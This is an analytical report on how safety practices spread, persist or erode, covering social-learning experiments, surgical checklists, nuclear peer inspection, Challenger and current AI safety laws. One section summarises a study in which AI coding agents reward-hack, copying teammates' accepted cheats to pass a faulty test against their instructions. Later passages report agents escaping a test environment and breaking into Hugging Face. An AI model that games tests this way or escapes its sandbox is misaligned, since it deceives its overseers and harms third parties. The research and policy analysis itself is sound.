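In most of these experiments, newcomers learned by watching. In Schotter and Sopher's *Social Learning & Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, departing players could also give advice. Each player took part in a coordination game for a short time, then handed over to a successor whose earnings affected the player's own. Advice did more to keep a convention going than a record of earlier play. A departing engineer's explanation of why a test matters may therefore do more to keep the test in use than a complete archive of its results. However, people who leave for a rival company have little stake in how their successors do.

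Advice can also change as people pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), people read about imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom purple berries are poisonous, and passed the information along chains of four generations. The first study, with 368 completed chains, found evidence that a plain warning about danger can turn into a norm. Such a change would help a safety practice survive, since a newcomer can follow "we never skip this test" without knowing its history. It would also leave the team less able to tell when the reason for the test no longer applies.

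### How many committed people it takes

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when some members refuse to conform, unlike the newcomers in the replacement experiments, who had no plan to change anything. They used ten online groups of about 20 people. In each round, members worked in pairs to name a face in a picture, and earned money if their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began to insist on a different one.

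The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and varied the share of confederates. Small minorities had almost no effect, but when confederates made up about 25% of a group, the rest consistently switched to the new name. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with standard economic theory, which suggests that 51% would have to start the change.

A tipping point can arise because people judge what is normal from a few recent encounters. Suppose a member switches to a new name once at least three of her last five partners have used it. The chance of this is below 1% if 10% of the group are committed to the new name, and about 10% if 25% are. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common in everyone else's encounters.

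In a safety team of 20, five people who always insisted on writing up near misses might therefore get the other 15 to do so too. Five people who always dismissed near misses could get the others to stop. Centola and colleagues expect the critical share to differ between settings, so 25% is not a reliable figure for planning. Their participants also had no stake in which name won, while a manager with a release date cares how long testing takes.

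*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* comes closer to testing that conflict. People's preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, so they had to weigh what they would gain by dropping it against what they would lose by differing from the group. A threshold model predicted well which groups would change, and many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them. Groups were more likely to change when members were helped to see that others would also benefit. If most of a company's researchers privately want more testing, an anonymous staff survey might do more to change the norm than another memo from the safety team.

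### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents now do much of the programming in AI teams, so it matters whether they copy each other as people do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

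Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In the team versions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

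The figures below are all for gpt-5.6-luna and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
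| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. That is slightly too strong, since 34% is far below 94%, though 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission. They can also learn a method from the record, because it contains working code that passes when every honest attempt has failed. This is a problem for incident checks, because a detailed log of how an agent got round a safety test could teach other agents to do it, even if every entry condemns the trick. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

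Two of the experiments come close to testing turnover. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on the next problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over the new problem with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect. A human team loses its memory slowly as people leave, but a company can start a new agent at any time, and what that agent inherits depends on the files it can read.

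Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no entry had a label. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so bad practice did not always carry over.

Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The ranking may therefore depend on the task, and a company can't assume that a model that behaves well in one setting will do so in another.

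None of this shows that good practice spreads in the same way. Agents rarely cheated alone, so honest examples had little room to improve their behaviour. Honest work could even lead to more cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Warnings worked if they arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But these warnings stopped agents from breaking a rule, which doesn't show that an example would lead them to take on extra work.

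To test a good habit, a researcher could give agents an optional safety check that takes time, plant one agent that always runs it, and see whether the others start running it too. The researcher would then remove that agent and replace the others one by one. Evidence from people suggests that the good habit would spread more slowly than the bad one. *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* (2015) cites an earlier finding that people adapt more readily to selfish norms than to cooperative ones.

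### From the laboratory to a company

The autokinetic experiments were short, and a wrong estimate neither harmed anyone nor lost business to a competitor. In an AI company, a safety practice has to survive months of work and pressure from people whose bonuses depend on the release, so it could fade faster than the laboratory results suggest.

A company has other advantages. It can choose recruits who already care about safety, train them for weeks and promote those who do the checks well, whereas participants in the dark room had only a few minutes with strangers. But the experimenters replaced one person at a time, so each newcomer joined people who knew the practice. A team that doubles in a year has far fewer experienced members for each newcomer.

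Vaid's results are easier to apply because the agents did the sort of programming that companies give to agents. But every problem contained a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Agents may be tempted to cheat less often in real work.

Among the replacement experiments, those by Baum and Richerson come closest to reproducing commercial pressure. Groups of ten undergraduates played a public-goods game, in which each person can gain by letting the others pay for something that benefits everyone. Punishing a free rider cost the punisher an amount that varied between series of groups. The groups still developed coordinated punishment over successive generations. The students played for tiny sums compared with the revenue from a new model, but the result suggests that people can hand down both a rule and the willingness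 to enforce it when breaking the rule is profitable.

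## Safety routines in surgery, nuclear power, chemicals and aerospace

Surgeons, reactor operators and rocket engineers have more in common with AI developers than drivers do. They are specialists who work in teams, their checks take judgement, and their employers have schedules to keep. Their industries have already tried much of what people now propose for AI.

### A checklist in eight hospitals and then in a whole province

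In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a safety checklist for surgery. The team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical checks, such as counting the sponges. Others have team members share information, such as their names and roles or what the surgeon thinks might go wrong.

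*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half, and thousands of hospitals later adopted the checklist.

From July 2010, Ontario made surgical safety checklists all but compulsory by requiring hospitals to report how often they used one and publishing the results. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each hospital adopted its checklist and another afterwards.

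| | Patients or operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight hospitals in the first study | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| The four of them in high-income countries | 3,878 | 0.9% and 0.6% | 10.3% and 7.1% |
| Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The four hospitals in rich countries are the fairest comparison, and the fall in deaths there could also have been due to chance. But their complications fell by almost a third, while Ontario's hardly changed.

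The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, thought the Ontario study might have missed a real benefit. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, he suggested that it covered too few operations, that they were not complex enough and that three months was too short. His point about numbers is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That rules out a halving, but not a smaller benefit that would still save many lives. His point about complexity is better, because 61% of the operations were on patients who went home the same day, and few such patients die. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, but that could also have been chance.

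### Why Ontario's patients did no better

Perhaps staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Often a nurse in the operating room decides whether to record the checklist as complete. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety research, thought the true figure was much lower. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever fills in a compulsory form will make sure every box is ticked.

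Researchers in Copenhagen have since measured this kind of ritual compliance on video. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 gynaecological operations at a hospital that used a 28-item version of the list. Teams held the first two rounds of checks in every operation and the last round in 80%. They completed 47% of the items, although the medical records showed 89% as completed. The eight-item round before the first cut typically took about 40 seconds.

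The staff had agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual. On the other hand, the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, which left out any silent checks. The study covers one operating room and can't show what happened in Ontario, but it makes Leape's suspicion much more believable.

Managers can get checklist forms filled in more completely without improving the checks themselves. At a hospital in Croatia, the director sent a letter insisting that staff use the surgical checklist, department heads attended meetings about it, and leaders then reviewed an audit of the forms. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that the forms went from 78.3% complete to 94.7%. The forms could not show whether team members spoke to each other any more than before.

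Leape also blamed a lack of preparation. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient, which is hard where the surgeon has always been in charge. He contrasted Ontario with a Michigan project to end infections from central lines, the tubes doctors place in large veins. In Michigan, each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and staff spent five months training and collecting data before changing anything.

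South Carolina prepared its hospitals for the surgical checklist in a similar way, with a voluntary twelve-step programme. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* reports that deaths fell 22% at the hospitals that completed it. But Healthcare IT News' *WHO checklist leads to fewer post-surgery deaths* reports that 14 hospitals completed the programme, while 44 others chose not to take part. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it are probably well managed, and might have improved without it.

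Scotland's result is harder to dismiss because all its acute hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths, with no similar improvement among other patients. Other parts of the programme may have caused some of the fall.

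Lack of preparation explains Ontario's results less well than Leape implied. The province required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach's team they had run some special intervention or educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early were presumably keener on it, yet their patients did no better than those at hospitals that adopted it later. A poor choice of checklist doesn't seem to explain the results either. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* stresses that teams should adapt the list to local needs, and few Ontario hospitals had written their own version, but results did not differ much between versions.

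The checklist may also have been less effective than the first study suggested. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to their critics that the items on the list could not together have halved deaths. Many of those items had been standard practice in North America for years. They also warned that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die. So a study that looks only at completed checklists will make the checklist seem better than it is.

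Results from one hospital in the original study partly support this doubt. Haynes and colleagues measured six safety steps, and staff at this hospital completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could chance, or the staff's knowledge that researchers were studying them. Later evidence is more favourable to the checklist. PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist-based surgical safety collaborative* notes that randomised trials have found a benefit, while results in everyday use have been mixed.

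The most likely explanation is that the checklist helps moderately when teams use it properly, and that many Ontario teams didn't. Nobody can be sure, because the province collected reports of checklist use but did not observe operations. The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t* compares this to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

A legal duty to evaluate AI models could leave regulators equally ignorant if they only collected completed reports. They would need to watch or repeat some evaluations. This should be easier than filming surgeons because an evaluation, unlike an operation, can be repeated by a regulator with access to the model.

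### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The instruments gave confusing readings, the operators misjudged the state of the reactor, and part of its core melted. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that staff at the plant had handled years of small faults with workarounds that gradually became standard practice.

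American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the plants' owners feared that another serious accident at any one plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

INPO sends each plant an inspection team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant. In the system Rees described, INPO's president then presented the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant was one of the worst had to sit there while his peers found out, which was much harder to ignore than a memo from his own safety department. Poor grades could also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer took them into account.

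This arrangement gave executives both of the beliefs that Bicchieri thinks a norm needs. They could see that other companies met the standard, and they knew those companies would think less of them if their own company didn't.

Peer pressure still failed at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed Philadelphia Electric's directors to act, and the company's top executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO owed much of its influence to the NRC's presence in the background.

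Plants became more reliable during the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility with a nuclear plant had joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time.

AI companies could copy the inspections, and having few companies would make it easier for executives to shame each other. But the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and inspections would let a rival's engineers see their most valuable work. A serious accident at one AI company may also harm the others less than a nuclear accident would harm other utilities, because its customers might move to them.

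### A chemical industry code without penalties

Chemical companies also had reason to worry about each other's accidents. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following year the Canadian industry launched a programme called Responsible Care, and the American industry association adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to safety and environmental codes of practice. But in the early years members reported their own progress, no outside inspector checked them, and they faced no real penalty for falling behind.

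In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

A likely reason is that the public couldn't tell careful members from careless ones, so careless members benefited from the programme's good name without paying for the improvements that careful members made. King and Lenox measured pollution, so their result doesn't rule out that the programme reduced accidents. Even so, it casts some doubt on the claim by Kroll and colleagues that chemicals was among the industries transformed by realising that their survival depended on safety. Knowing that they shared a reputation evidently wasn't enough to make companies protect it. The American association later required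 its members to obtain outside certification.

The contrast with INPO suggests that a small industry can police itself if its members inspect each other and somebody can punish the worst of them. It doesn't prove this, because the two industries differed in many other ways. Chemical companies were more numerous than nuclear utilities, made thousands of different products and competed with each other. AI companies are few, like the utilities, but compete with each other as the chemical companies did.

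### Whether culture can come before law

Arbel argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that a safety culture can develop before the law requires one. Arbel uses "culture" to mean what people do when nobody is looking, such as whether a nurse reports an accident in surgery or covers for the surgeon. The essay's examples include INPO, which taught professional safety norms before regulators wrote them into rules, and Volvo's three-point belt, which came nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. If Arbel is right, governments can start with rewards, and so strengthen the people inside AI companies who already care about safety.

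The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may have set norms before particular rules existed, but it did so after the Three Mile Island accident and under a regulator that could close plants. That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already existed when the accident happened in 1979. The presidential commission on the accident blamed both the NRC and the industry.

The Volvo example has a similar gap, because the carmaker fits the belt but the driver decides whether to wear it. Most British cars had belts long before most British drivers wore them. New Hampshire would be a better example for Arbel, since most adults there wear belts although the law doesn't require them to.

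Arbel emphasizes prestige, arguing that companies can't easily fake it and that its effects tend to last. The essay cites a scheme in which the American workplace-safety agency awards a flag to sites that meet its standards. Injury rates at these sites are about half the industry average. But a site needs a good safety record to qualify, so the scheme may identify safe employers without making them safer. Prestige can also be misplaced, as in the early years of Responsible Care, when membership gave respectability to companies that were improving more slowly than their rivals.

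Arbel is more persuasive about gaps in knowledge. Legislators can't require a good safety evaluation until somebody has invented one, and Arbel concedes that AI has no equivalent of the three-point belt yet. Tax credits and prizes could pay for the research. Once leading companies had adopted a method, courts could treat it as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, which would spread it to companies that had not adopted it by choice.

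### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Surgical teams in Copenhagen skipped items on their checklist. The Challenger disaster is more troubling, because NASA carried out its formal reviews and launched anyway.

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but when engineers examined boosters after some of the early flights, they found that it had. They investigated, concluded that the rings still had a margin of safety, and reported the damage in the formal review before the next flight. As more shuttles came back safely, the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

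On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber rings in the booster joints would not seal in the cold. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's management withdrew the objection. The senior officials who gave final approval did not know about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

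In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan found that the managers who approved the launch had believed it was safe and had largely followed NASA's own procedures. She rejected the common assumption that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. What she called "normalization of deviance" looks deviant mainly to outsiders, because the people involved saw each decision as a small, well-documented step from the one before.

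Their confidence rested on weak statistics. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, which nobody would have knowingly accepted, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Those 24 safe flights therefore gave little indication of whether the risk was one in 25 or one in 1,000.

### Four mechanisms and the AI companies

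Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from Vaughan and other writers on disasters, and argue that all four operate in AI companies. Their three cases are Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

| Mechanism | In the disasters | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
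| Production pressure | NASA's schedule had slipped, and engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition makes safety work look like a delay, and people who urge caution have to prove their case |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A release without an accident seems to confirm that both the model and its tests are sound |
| Structural secrecy | Warning signs at Three Mile Island never reached people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
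| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee | Companies write, run and enforce their own evaluation policies |

The 737 MAX is Kroll and colleagues' clearest example of weak oversight. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled, so it added software called MCAS to compensate by pushing the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and each time somebody judged the result acceptable. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version had important differences. Some of the regulator's engineers objected to parts of the certification process, but their managers overruled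 them.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can "complete every safety process" and still drift towards failure. This is a serious problem for the seat-belt argument. If they are right, a law could make evaluations routine, and the routine could then reassure people about a growing risk.

Kroll and colleagues describe something similar at Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran an internal stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and changed the model's assumptions in response. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

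False assurance is probably the easiest of the four mechanisms to recognise in AI. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Rehberger argues that companies drop human oversight because nothing went wrong last time, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

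### The trouble with studying only disasters

All three main cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in failure. This limits their argument more than they acknowledge, because nearly every company has deadlines and departments that don't talk to each other, and most never cause a catastrophe.

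Studying disasters in ever greater detail can't show how much more likely they are under heavy production pressure. We would also need to know how many organisations without disasters were under the same pressure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 organisations had a disaster, and all 10 were under pressure. If 890 of the other 990 were too, an organisation under pressure had a 10 in 900 chance of disaster, or 1.1%, barely above the 1% average. If only 90 of the others were, the chance was 10 in 100, or 10%.

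Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered how researchers had applied the concept of normalised deviance in high-risk industries, so it was likely to find examples. Comparing similar organisations that did and didn't have accidents would provide better evidence. Arbel points to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work under constant pressure and have very few disasters. If the four mechanisms are just as common there, they do little to predict disasters. If they are rarer, researchers could find out what limits them.

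The cases also don't fit the theory equally well. Years of successful flights had reassured NASA, but MCAS was new to the airliner, so a long run of luck played less of a part in its approval. Barkett and colleagues write that the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the historical cases and appear together in AI companies. If so, roughly one disaster supports each mechanism, and none shows what happens when all four combine.

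They propose a way to look for drift before an accident, using the safety policies that AI companies publish and revise. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and become more permissive. Anthropic's decision to evaluate its models less often could be learning or drift, because a drifting company might give the same reasonable explanation. A single revision proves little, so the test needs a long series of revisions from several companies.

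The theory can be useful even if it doesn't predict reliably. Challenger alone proves that a danger can get through formal reviews after people inside the organisation have seen and described it. A regulator can act on that risk without knowing how often this happens.

### What a company can't install

Barkett and colleagues would have safety staff report outside the management chain that is under pressure to release, and would require written answers to their objections. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that a release moves to its next stage only when positive evidence shows it is safe. For incidents, they recommend a reporting system like the one in American aviation, which takes anonymous reports and looks for systemic faults without punishing the person who reports them.

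These are sensible proposals, but Kroll and colleagues explain why a company could adopt all of them and change little. They object to treating culture as a tool because the same measure can have very different effects depending on who has power and what people expect to happen when they use it. Written records, for example, can help a team work through a decision, or staff can fill them in afterwards to satisfy an auditor.

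Appointing an official critic has the same weakness. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the dissent is only part of the procedure. A critic needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Thiokol's engineers had the information and a chance to speak, but they could not stop the launch.

Kroll and colleagues emphasise that the organisation must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. A junior pilot can take over from a senior one in an emergency only if the airline has already accepted that this will sometimes cost it money. Without such an agreement, staff have to argue the point afresh each time, usually when a deadline is close, although a safety routine is supposed to make that argument unnecessary.

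Even an organisation with a strong safety routine can make an exception to it. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme checks the quality of work on submarine hulls, and the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Kroll and colleagues recount that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, though nobody has established for certain why it sank.

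## What AI companies are seen to do about evaluations and incidents

Outsiders can't watch an AI company's staff at work, but they can see what the company publishes, when, and which rules applied at the time. A safety practice may rest on a legal duty, a promise or custom. In the seat-belt argument, the legal duty comes first and custom follows. The largest AI companies, however, were already publishing safety frameworks and test results before any law required it. California's legislature acknowledged this in the first American law on the subject, finding that the major developers had made such frameworks "an industry best practice", although some of them reported too little (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

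### What the laws require

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

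Under SB 53, each company decides in its own framework which tests to run and what score is too dangerous, and a company that breaks its framework breaks the law. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Those justifications should at least help researchers test, as Barkett and colleagues proposed, whether revisions follow safety findings or rivals' releases.

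*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's legislators dropped outside audits from the final version of their RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

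The EU's AI Act applies to more models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

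The table's information on New York comes from Davis Polk, and its information on Illinois comes from Latham & Watkins. The last row covers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

| | Testing | Incident reports | Outside audits | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers must evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models, including with adversarial tests | Serious incidents without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
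| California SB 53 | Developers follow their own framework and publish a summary at release | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | The same kinds of incident as in California | Every year, from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
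| White House Accord | Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment | To a committee of the company's own board | An outside auditor or evaluator | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. The imaginary company earns an extra $20 million by skipping an evaluation and releasing two weeks early. Even if California were certain to impose the maximum fine for one violation, the company would be $19 million ahead. If its worldwide turnover were $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, and skipping would lose money on average once the chance of that fine passed about 3.3%. Neither calculation includes damage to the company's reputation or the cost of lawsuits. If deterrence is behind good conduct in California, it probably comes more from publicity than from the fine.

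The duties also apply to very few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in late January 2026 OpenAI was the only publicly known company subject to all of SB 53's duties. Others may well qualify, but outsiders can't easily tell because many companies don't disclose how much computing power they used to train their models.

### A promise with dates

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company has controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems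 by accident, which had already happened at three of the companies.

The agreement created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord also had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the companies accepted in December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. No date applies to the auditors' findings, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive no report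 for two years without breaking its commitments.

On McAdams's theory, even an unenforceable agreement can help if each company will accept an audit as long as the other five do. An agreement like this won't be enough if a company would prefer a lenient auditor for itself and strict ones for its rivals. The published commitments set no standard for the audit.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (quoted in Mission Local).

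In the most serious American case so far, California then sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that it broke its own internal policies. SB 53 forbids breaking a published framework, but the title page instead cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are general laws much older than the AI industry. SB 53 may still play a part, because the unfair-competition law covers business practices that other laws prohibit.

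The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to find out what had happened, and an office that only receives summaries would have little chance.

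The European Commission has only been able to fine these developers since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

### How regularly companies publish their tests

A company usually reports its safety tests in a system card or model card, a document published alongside a new model. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did this for most of their major models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, these companies and others, including Meta and xAI, had also pledged to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carried them out.

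Three releases in 2025 show how firm the practice was:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. It had described the first version as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card only in August.

All three companies could give a reason or catch up later, and none faced a penalty. But the response to Grok 4 is some of the best evidence that a norm existed. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised it too. Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires people to expect disapproval if they break it, and Marks and Barak expressed such disapproval. However, both worked for competitors,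 and it is unknown whether their criticism led xAI to publish the card.

The practice was much weaker outside the leading group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 graded seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The best overall grade was a C+, both then and in the next edition that December. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose what to grade, but anyone can check whether a company has published a test.

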